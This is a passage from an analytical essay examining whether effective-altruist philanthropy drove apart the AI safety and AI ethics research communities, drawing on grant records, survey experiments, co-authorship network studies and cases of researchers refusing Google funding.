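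They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums that debate the future of AI. She then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on those forums in her spare time. None of these steps requires a large grant, but donors can pay for the group, the career advice and the prizes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes research standards for the field, summarises the study's main worry as intellectual monoculture in a community that gains influence from close networks and shared jargon, and whose members rely heavily on trust and reputation.

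Ahmed told Hendrix that she began the study because Bankman-Fried's money looked likely to boost an already close-knit group. His fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a term off teaching to do research, and some of them saw this as an ordinary grant. She and her colleagues had also seen forum posts advising people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism.

The study is good evidence that donors paid for what holds the AI safety community together. It is weaker evidence that they created the community, because it describes only AI safety. AI ethics researchers have their own conference, institutes and foundations, and without a comparison it is hard to tell whether safety researchers are unusually insular or dependent on donors. Ahmed had earlier worked with AI Now, an institute on the ethics side.

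The fall of FTX was a rough test of whether the community depended on Bankman-Fried. In 2022 Ahmed asked her co-authors what their study would be worth if the community had dissolved a year later. By 2024 she thought the community was bigger than ever. So it did not depend on him, though Open Philanthropy and other donors were still funding it.

Research topics also follow grants less closely than Gebru suggests. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. In AI governance, funding was high relative to publications. These figures leave out the salaries that AI companies pay, so they can't rule out that money influenced research in other ways, but they make it less likely that philanthropists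 set the whole agenda.

### Students and legislators

Whether the field drew people away from present harms depends on what they would have done otherwise. A student who joins a safety group might have gone on to study fairness, or might have taken an ordinary software job. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that reaching students early was a smart move because their views then stay "locked in place for a long time". If so, recruitment could have lasting effects, but that doesn't show how many recruits AI ethics lost. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends the fellowship programme to donors, says that every fellow who had finished it stayed in policy or public service, but not what they would have worked on without it.

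The Washington fellowships are better documented. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. By October 2023, the three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million in two grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and more than $15 million to RAND in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

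Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the First Monday issue, told Hendrix that effective-altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Bordelon documented a much smaller sum, though Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine would not tell him how much the organization had spent since the first grant.

Critics feared all this would crowd out laws on bias, privacy and misinformation. Venkatasubramanian said Congress has so little attention for technology that "we get one shot". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought Open Philanthropy's experts might help bring in licences for advanced AI, which would protect the largest companies from competition. Levine replied that licensing would burden those companies most.

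Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But Open Philanthropy said in a 2022 document that it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it expected no particular worldview.

Some fellows had little chance to divert anyone from present harms. A spokesman for Senator Todd Young said the fellow in Young's office worked mainly on biotechnology and had limited involvement in AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its AI fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. But there is evidence that the safety message reached senators. Mitt Romney said that testimony from RAND's Jeff Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Neither he nor the critics named a bill on present harms that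 failed because of that message.

### Do extinction stories reduce concern about bias?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a simpler version of the claim on the public in three survey experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans for Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for Study 2, and 4,800 Americans for Study 3.

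The researchers assigned some participants to read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

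Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If such stories distract people from immediate harms, they should also lower ratings of those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
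| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted p-value accounts for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered significant. Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 looks like distraction. It just missed significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The unadjusted result from Study 3 implies a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so the usual effect on that measure is unlikely to be a drop of 0.42.

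The experiments are fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms. Participants also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups, tested campaign messages and likewise found that concern rises when the harm is personal, such as job loss or damage to mental health. They say campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long.

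*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But people can worry about two things at once more easily than they can work on both. A student equally worried about bias and extinction still has to choose a doctoral subject, and a committee can't use the same morning for hearings on bioweapons and hiring software. A funder's choice may also depend on a handful of people whose views are very different from the public average.

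Open Philanthropy's grants to AI safety took money from AI ethics only if it would otherwise have funded ethics, and it might have spent the money on malaria instead. The grants could still have drawn some talent away from AI ethics by making safety careers easier to enter.

### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the critics' case into formal steps. The argument as they reconstruct it runs:

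1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives who favour self-regulation dominate policy debates, lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

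They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the worry about AI and the investment in generative AI, which grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Executives have dominated debates about other industries too, usually by playing down risks, as tobacco companies did. They find little evidence that companies talk mainly about the future. Google, for example, publicly apologised for biased images. California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

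Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, but grant that there could be some distraction. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a regulator who cared only about takeover would skip it.

The paper's examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A critic could also defend a weaker argument in which one of the four effects is enough. Gebru's main complaint is about money, whereas the reconstructed argument is about talk and leaves out grants, campus groups and fellowships. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which funds safety research. That is a reason to check the examples, most of which are on the public record.

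### Which came first, the division or the money?

If grants split the two fields, the split should have appeared after the grants. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) is the main source for the dates of the early conferences and institutes below, and Bordelon is the source for most of the later grants. The list of grants is incomplete.

| Years | Papers, meetings and institutes | Some large gifts and grants |
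|---|---|---|
| 2000–2014 | Yudkowsky's institute; Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Small budgets from private donors |
| 2015–2016 | Puerto Rico conference on safe AI; *Concrete Problems*; Center for Human-Compatible AI | Musk's $10 million; $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy |
| 2017–2018 | Asilomar conference on AI principles; AI Now Institute; first fairness conference; *Gender Shades* | $30 million from Open Philanthropy to OpenAI; $26 million for ethics from Hoffman, Omidyar and others |
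| 2019–2021 | Gebru's paper on large language models | $97 million from Open Philanthropy to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| 2022–2023 | Gebru's essay in Wired; reports on Washington fellows | FTX's fund; $3 million for Horizon fellows; over $15 million to RAND |

The ideas behind AI safety are older than effective-altruist money. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that the dominance of machines was coming "nearer and nearer". In Gebru and Torres's account, too, the beliefs came before the grants. Torres says two of DeepMind's founders started the company because of ideas about superintelligence. Google had bought it by 2014, a year before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority. But rich donors were involved early. Gebru says Musk and Thiel put money into both DeepMind and Yudkowsky's institute.

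The quarrel also began before most of the spending. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published a comment in Nature called "There is a blind spot in AI research". Hoes and Gilardi cite it as an early example of the worry that misguided fears about AI divert resources.

AI ethics researchers were also the first of the two groups to have their own conference. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), AI safety still had no independent conference and relied on workshops at general machine-learning meetings. After six years of grants, safety researchers were still presenting their work at meetings that ethics researchers could attend.

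The dates fit the claim that money deepened the split better than the claim that it started it. The Future of Life Institute began requiring a link to AGI in its 2018 grant competition, just as fairness researchers were setting up their conference. The angriest public exchanges came in 2022 and 2023, after the largest grants. But ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 made AI's dangers front-page news, which would have raised the stakes of the argument even without donors' money.

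### Other causes

Academic training alone would have kept many researchers in the two fields apart. Sociologists who study discrimination and computer scientists who study reward functions read different journals, whoever pays them. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* attributes past conflict between the groups to differences in motivation and approach, but describes a large overlap in what they want from AI.

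The two fields' ideas did not require a split. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition under which any research that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. *Gender Shades* would qualify, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that safety researchers and organisations don't talk about their field that way. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from present systems can make existential risks worse, which would give the two fields a shared subject.

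The most plausible way that grants could have widened the gap between the two fields is by helping safety researchers work outside universities. A researcher who depends on a university has to satisfy colleagues and reviewers with other interests. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, which is easier when a donor pays for independent laboratories and forums. But much of the 2015 round went to university researchers, which would have tied safety more closely to the rest of computer science.

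The effect of employment at AI companies on the split is harder to separate from that of philanthropy. By Gebru's account, Google fired her and her colleague Margaret Mitchell over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She then watched OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders spoke of safety, build larger models. An ethics researcher might resent safety researchers because of what their employers sell. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI connects this grievance to effective-altruist money, although Levine said the grant was to support safety work and bought no shares.

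Politics and personal conflict made matters worse, because a disagreement about research priorities is harder to settle between people who already distrust each other's politics. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement before turning against it, now calls its leading thinkers "pro-extinctionists" because they hope that enhanced "post-humans" will succeed our species. People described this way are unlikely to propose joint work with their critics.

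### Who attacked whom?

Some effective altruists say that the hostility ran mostly from ethics towards safety. One participant in a forum discussion said he had only seen it in that direction, though he was sure his sample was biased. Another answered that ethics researchers were responding in words to harm that safety researchers had helped to cause by working on large models. A third doubted that the angriest people on Twitter were typical attendees of the fairness conference.

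Safety supporters were not always polite either. One reader, commenting on a copy of Gebru's Wired essay posted to an effective altruism forum, referred to "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces" written in "the language of wokeism". Another thought she was wrong to see the movement as a front for investors, but said the best way to prove her wrong would be to work on the harms she described. That second reader would have been happy to see language models withdrawn from public use.

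Bordelon's report had a similarly mixed reception. *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon fellowship and EA* complained that it made the movement look as if it were "extending shadowy tendrils" into government. One reply raised a different concern, citing the campaigner Holly Elmore, who had written that many effective-altruist institutions would not pay for public campaigns to pause AI because doing so could reduce their influence inside AI companies.

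Effective-altruist money could have helped split the fields even if ethics researchers started most of the fights. Gebru was angry partly because of the money. If the grants provoked the attacks and the attacks drove the fields apart, then the grants contributed to the split, even if safety researchers were never hostile.

### What would show that money was the cause?

The best evidence would come from comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have been similar beforehand. Researchers could do this for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition if the reviewers' scores were available. If the money widened the gap between the two fields, the winners would later have cited and co-authored with fewer ethics researchers than the applicants who narrowly missed out.

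The FTX bankruptcy is useful for the same reason, since few grantees probably expected it. Some lost their funding within weeks, while those with other donors kept theirs. If grants were keeping the two fields apart, researchers who lost them should have moved back towards universities and shared conferences.

One could test the effect on students by comparing universities that received recruitment grants early with similar ones that received them later. A rise in safety careers at the early universities would show that the grants worked, but it would support the charge of distraction only if the number of students going into fairness research also fell or grew more slowly.

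Researchers could run a similar test in Congress, because TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for technology fellows. They could count the bills, hearings and questions on algorithmic bias from each office before and after its fellow arrived. If work on bias fell in offices with Horizon fellows but held steady in offices with the other fellows, Venkatasubramanian's fear would have solid support. If it held steady in both groups while work on catastrophic risk grew, the evidence would favour the RAND spokesman's claim that analysts could discuss both subjects at the same time.

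## How separate are the two fields in their publications?

AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly write papers with people in their own field, and about 95% of their papers don't discuss the other field's positions. But the two studies behind these findings probably overstate the separation because of how they sorted authors and papers. Half of the authors in one study had written on both subjects, according to its keywords. Neither study recorded who paid for the research, so they can't be used to test the charge that donors' money drove the fields apart.

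### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, which a keyword search reduced to 11,831. Keywords alone were unreliable, with false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics in a trial on papers whose subject was known. They therefore had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge from each title and abstract whether the main topic was AI ethics, AI safety or neither, which left 6,442 papers. Two people checked 120 of these judgements. One agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

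Roytburg and Miller then drew a network in which each point is an author and a link joins two people who have written a paper together. A hypothetical network of six authors helps explain their measures. Ana, Ben and Cleo work on safety and have all written with one another, and Dev, Eve and Finn have done the same in ethics. Cleo and Dev have also written one paper together, so the network has seven links.

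Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group. Here it is six out of seven, or 86%. In the real network it was 83.1%. Some links would stay within a group by chance, though, so the raw share is hard to judge. The physicist Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, corrects for this with a coefficient r:

r = (observed share − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

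The coefficient, r, is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when the groups are completely separate. Each field in the small network has half of the link ends, so random mixing would put 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 of the links within a field, and r is 0.71. If each field also had half of the link ends in the real network, r would be 0.66. For comparison, Newman calculated an r of 0.62 for race among sexual partners in San Francisco, using data from a 1992 study.

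Roytburg and Miller also measured the number of steps between people in the two fields. In the example network, Cleo and Dev are one step apart, while Ana and Eve are three steps apart. Five of the nine pairs with one person from each field (56%) are within two steps. Keeping the links but assigning the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random would put an average of 73% of safety-ethics pairs within two steps. In the real network, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps, compared with 21.5% expected from random labels.

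Every shortest path between the two groups of three runs through Cleo and Dev. In the real network, 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields ran through the 1% of authors with the most connections. Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the fields depends on a small number of people.

### Why these figures overstate the gap

The top 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the paths, but they were still on 52.9% when the labels were randomly shuffled. Only about five points of the 58.0% are therefore related to the division between safety and ethics. The baseline is high because people with many co-authors are on many of the paths however the labels are assigned. In the small network, Cleo and Dev have the most co-authors, so they would be on 87% of the paths on average, whoever was called a safety researcher.

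Losing its best-connected members would damage almost any research network. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1%'s share fell to zero, which they took as a sign of fragility. But it also fell to zero with shuffled labels, and in a third network where each author had as many co-authors as before, but drawn at random.

The distances also look different when broken down by field. The table gives the percentage of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

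| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

Pairs of authors from different fields are the least likely to be connected within three steps, as would be expected if the fields were separate. But within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a safety author than to another ethics author. Ethics researchers seem to work in smaller or more scattered groups, which accounts for some of the distance between the fields.

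A bigger problem is that any homophily figure depends on how the analysis treats the 51% of authors whose papers matched both sets of keywords. Cleo and Dev would probably both count as "mixed" in this way because of their joint paper. If they keep their original labels, homophily is 86%. If they form a third group, only three of the seven links join people from the same group, and homophily is 43%. If they are left out, only the Ana–Ben and Eve–Finn links remain, and homophily is 100%.

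Roytburg and Miller also took their labels and links from the same papers. Two people who write a safety paper together both get a safety match and a link to each other. If every author had written a single paper, and each paper matched only one field, homophily would be 100% even if people had chosen their co-authors at random. Roytburg and Miller counted only authors with at least two papers, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Shuffling labels among authors doesn't correct for it either, because co-authors then no longer share their joint paper's label. A fairer baseline would come from shuffling the labels among papers and working out each author's field again.

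The language model's instructions added to the problem. They had no category for papers about both subjects, and they listed interpretability under safety and transparency under ethics, although a paper that explains a model's decisions could fit under either. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author, instead of linking people, homophily fell to 71.2%.

The conference data leave out journals, workshops, company reports and online forums, which probably makes the fields look closer than they are. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that some alignment researchers publish mainly on the forum LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told it that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". When David Krueger, an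 AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. These researchers are unlikely to have many co-authors in AI ethics, so including them would probably raise homophily.

### Do papers discuss the other field?

Researchers who never write together may still read and answer each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for this in the text of 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how directly it addresses the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high, and sorted the papers into four types by whether they scored high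 or low on each scale.

| Type | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers were classed as disengaged from the other field, 72 papers as coexisting with it, 59 as bridging the two and 32 as confronting it. In ethics, 75% of papers never mentioned safety, and in safety, 60% never mentioned ethics.

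Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Some argued that people who fear losing control of AI assume the systems work better than they often do, and others that attention to future existential threats hides the harm AI already causes. This fits the impression of some effective altruists that most of the hostility came from the ethics side. But 26 papers is a small number, and the data don't include social media or forums, where much of the quarrel took place. A safety researcher who thinks fairness is unimportant can also leave it out of a paper, which would then count as disengaged rather than confrontational.

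"Disengaged" is a broad category. Under the scoring instructions, a paper that uses the other field's topics without addressing its positions gets a 1, the lowest score for engagement. An ethics paper could be entirely about how human feedback shapes a chatbot, a standard safety topic, and still score 1. A passing mention earns a 2, which also counts as low. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* briefly praises research on fairness and privacy, and would probably be disengaged by this standard. 21% of the ethics papers and 34% of the safety papers were disengaged, though all of them mentioned the other field somewhere.

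The 95.4% figure also has no baseline. Most papers in any specialised field solve one narrow problem and don't discuss views from neighbouring fields. Scoring computer vision and language processing papers in the same way would show whether ethics and safety researchers ignore each other unusually often.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's choice of papers probably lowered the number that bridge the fields. They gathered part of the safety collection from a list of 35 laboratories and other sources, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They excluded "sociotechnical AI safety", which brings social science into safety research, because they thought its meaning was still unclear, though they acknowledge that it is a natural candidate for bridging the fields.

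### How reliable are the scores?

A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare types, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged papers.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two raters agree on 70% of papers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Newman applied the same correction to homophily, and *Segregated interactions in urban and online space* (2019) describes the two measures as equivalent. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, so the people and the model often disagreed.

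Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores when the reasons convinced them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62. They call the check independent, but only the first pair of figures came from people who hadn't seen the model's reasons.

Some of the changes may have been corrections, since a person can miss a passage that the model found. But people also tend to adopt a machine's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), groups of annotators labelled quotations with or without a model's suggestions. Labels made with the suggestions overlapped with the model's at least about 40% more. One way to separate correction from persuasion would be to give annotators plausible reasons for deliberately wrong scores and count how often they switch.

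The sample of disengaged papers was also small. Even if all 100 had been classified correctly, up to about 3% of the remaining disengaged papers could still be misclassified, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is roughly 100 papers, compared with 163 in the three rare types combined. Disengagement would fall only from 95.4% to about 92.5%, so the main finding would hold, but the numbers of bridging and confrontational papers are much less certain.

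### Problems that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also listed the risks and remedies that each paper discussed, and found seven kinds of risk that both fields address. One is distributional shift, where safety researchers study how a system's performance falls when conditions change, and ethics researchers study whether it falls more for some groups of people. Both fields worry that nobody can explain a model's decisions, that benchmarks don't measure what their makers claim, and that malicious users will jailbreak a model (trick it into ignoring its rules). Both also study weak governance, secrecy about training data, and poor specification of what a system should do.

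The remedies also overlap, including some auditing methods. The closest match is research on learning what people value. Safety researchers train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should learn. About 31% of the bridging papers dealt with moral and normative reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. Confrontational papers also tended to cover this subject, and some questioned whether anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target for a machine.

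By contrast, about 20% of disengaged papers were about technical robustness, or making systems resist attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers were. Researchers interested in the other field seem to discuss values and rules rather than engineering.

The separation between the two fields may be a missed opportunity, because a safeguard developed in one can cause harms that the other studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased language models against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would count such a method as a success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest studying systematically how the two fields' safeguards interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

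They also suggest joint work on what a test of an AI system can prove. About three-quarters of the papers in the rare types addressed this question (53 of 71 from ethics and 70 of 92 from safety). At the other extreme, only six papers covered whether many AI systems can be dangerous together even if each is safe alone.

These results come from another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check its reading against independent human judgements. The model recorded whether papers endorsed, qualified, contested or merely described each risk or remedy. It found only about 17 cases of contesting among 1,254 entries, which looks odd because 32 of the papers were supposed to be confrontational. It may have recorded some outright rejections as mild reservations.

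The two fields' texts have grown more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the average ethics paper. This could reflect shared interests, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that it could also come from researchers using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

### A test using funding acknowledgements

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding may be one of the main causes of confrontation, and they ask whether some sources of money encourage it. According to their own acknowledgements, Schmidt Sciences, which also funds AI safety research, partly funded Kasirzadeh's work. One paper proves nothing about donors in general, but researchers could look for an answer by collecting the same information from thousands of papers.

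Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) have already done a similar analysis of company funding in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They used the acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences to sort them into company-funded papers, papers with public or nonprofit funding, and papers with no declared funding. They checked the names of funders with more than ten papers by hand, merged different spellings, and used software to match the rest. Then they counted which kinds of paper each group cited.

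Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, which Gnewuch and colleagues describe as growing insularity. But papers in the other two groups had an even stronger tendency to cite their own group. Anyone who looked only at company-funded papers could therefore mistake a common tendency for an effect of company money. A test of catastrophic-risk funders would need comparison groups for the same reason.

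Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data are public, so a researcher could start with those papers and sort them by declared source of support: catastrophic-risk funders such as Coefficient Giving, foundations such as Ford and MacArthur that support AI ethics, public agencies, companies, or none. A paper would often belong to more than one group. *The LLM Effect* (2024), a study of how language models influence the people who use them, acknowledges support from a Defense Department programme, the National Science Foundation and a Microsoft research scheme.

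A test of whether funding keeps the fields apart should compare papers on one topic, because safety papers on reward functions would cite little fairness research whoever funded them. Interpretability would suit, since both fields work on it. If funding does separate the fields, interpretability papers backed by catastrophic-risk funders should cite ethics research less often than publicly funded ones from the same years. If papers backed by Ford and MacArthur cite safety research just as rarely, the cause is more likely to be specialised funding in general than anything particular to effective altruism.

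Funders choose whom to support, so a difference between funded and unfunded researchers could also mean that funders picked people who already had no interest in ethics. Comparing each researcher's papers before and after a first grant would help test this, especially alongside the papers of similar researchers who received no grant in the same years.

About 5.2% of safety papers fall into one of the three rare types, which is too few for this test. A researcher would need about 870 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to half that rate, and the whole safety collection has only about 1,770. It would be easier to count papers that mention the other field at all, as 40% of safety papers do. About 360 papers per group would be enough to tell 40% from 30%.

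Acknowledgements will not show all of the funding. Gnewuch and colleagues treat their figures as a minimum because authors sometimes forget to name a funder. A salaried employee of Redwood Research may not think to thank Coefficient Giving, and some forum posts have advised people not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Matching authors' employers to the funders' published grant lists would recover some of the missing funding. The researcher would also have to count Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving as one funder.

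The test would also miss research that nobody proposed. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that funding calls for technical work discourage researchers from proposing studies of people, and gives OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants as an example. Cost discourages them further, since a rigorous study of how people use AI can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a computational paper can cost less than $1,000. Papers and their acknowledgements don't show who read a call and decided not to apply, but a survey of researchers in both fields could.

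## Have AI ethics researchers refused this money?

The public record contains no clear case of an AI ethics researcher, institute or conference turning down money from an effective-altruist donor, but it also contains hardly any offers to them. Several publicly refused money from Google in 2021, so people in the field are willing to turn down a funder openly. Refusal may still have contributed to the funding gap, because researchers who object to a donor can choose not to apply, and nobody records that.

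### Criticism without refusals

A declined offer or a returned grant is better evidence of refusal than a policy against taking money from certain donors, since those donors may never have offered any.

Most of what Timnit Gebru has said about effective-altruist donors is criticism. According to the transcript in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she said that AI researchers could once avoid people who feared superintelligence but no longer could, because those people were now "at the forefront of all of the funding". In Wired, she named Musk, Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried among these donors but didn't mention an offer from any of them. One post on an effective altruism forum argued that Gebru and Margaret Mitchell "should be given as much support as possible", but it was not an offer of funding.

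The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* for keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education. A university that followed her advice would refuse both effective-altruist grants and grants from the Ford Foundation. She names no university that has done so.

Researchers had little time to refuse money from the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity, because it opened in early 2022 and its staff resigned that November. Returning an FTX grant after the bankruptcy would not clearly count as a refusal, because creditors might have claimed the money anyway.

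AI safety groups may have come closest to a policy against taking Open Philanthropy's money. A participant in an online discussion wrote that METR and the Alignment Research Center had mostly tried to avoid it to limit conflicts of interest. This account is second-hand, but it suggests that people can decline money from a donor whose aims they share.

Researchers who accepted the money are easier to find than researchers who refused it. Peter Asaro and Heather Roff took grants from Musk's gift in 2015, and Meena Jagadeesan worked partly on fairness while she held an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Those grants came before the angriest exchanges of 2022 and 2023, so the same people might refuse the money now.

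### Refusals of Google's money in 2021

Gebru said that Google fired her in December 2020, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell, who had led its ethical AI team with Gebru.

Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied for a Google award in late November, just before Gebru left. He thought Google was building a strong ethics team. On 10 March 2021 Google offered him $60,000 to study how companies use AI that claims to detect emotions. He declined "in solidarity with Drs. Gebru and Mitchell", according to *Google wants to give researchers money*, a CNN report carried by KTVZ. A Google spokesperson said Stark was the first person to turn down any of more than 6,500 grants over 15 years. Vijay Chidambaram, a computer scientist at the University of Texas who had received $30,000 from Google in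 2018, said he could no longer accept its money.

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) suspended Google's sponsorship for 2021. Google had sponsored every meeting since the first in 2018. VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship* notes that DeepMind, which Google owns, was also a sponsor, so the break with Google was only partial.

On 10 May three groups that support under-represented researchers ended their sponsorships with Google. In their joint statement, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021) also condemned the dismissal of April Christina Curley, which they considered a setback for recruiting Black engineers. They wanted Google to allow research critical of its products and invited its leaders to a meeting. Another statement that year, reported by Inside Higher Ed, urged universities to stop taking Google's money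 until the company accepted externally enforced standards of research integrity.

| Who | Whose money | What they did | Evidence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luke Stark | Google | Declined $60,000 | Strong: a specific offer |
| Black in AI, Queer in AI, Widening NLP | Google | Ended sponsorship until Google changed | Strong: gave up existing support |
| FAccT | Google | Suspended sponsorship for 2021 | Fairly strong, but temporary |
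| Vijay Chidambaram | Google | Said he would accept no more | A personal policy, from outside AI ethics |
| METR, Alignment Research Center | Open Philanthropy | Reportedly avoided it | Weak: second-hand, and from AI safety |
| Alice Crary | All private donors | Argued that education should do without them | An argument |
| Timnit Gebru | Effective-altruist donors | Criticised them | General hostility |

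These researchers had a specific grievance against Google, and most of them had something from Google to give up. Few AI ethics groups had any such tie to a catastrophic-risk funder. The other FAccT sponsors VentureBeat names are Microsoft and the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

Stark was also unusual in his own field. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), which compares technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's, found that 58% of AI ethics faculty had financial ties to big technology companies. That figure includes people who once worked for a company or whose graduate study a company helped fund, and according to VentureBeat, the sample came from four prominent universities. Even so, it suggests that AI ethics researchers as a group have not shunned donors whose conduct they study.

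### How Gebru funded her own institute

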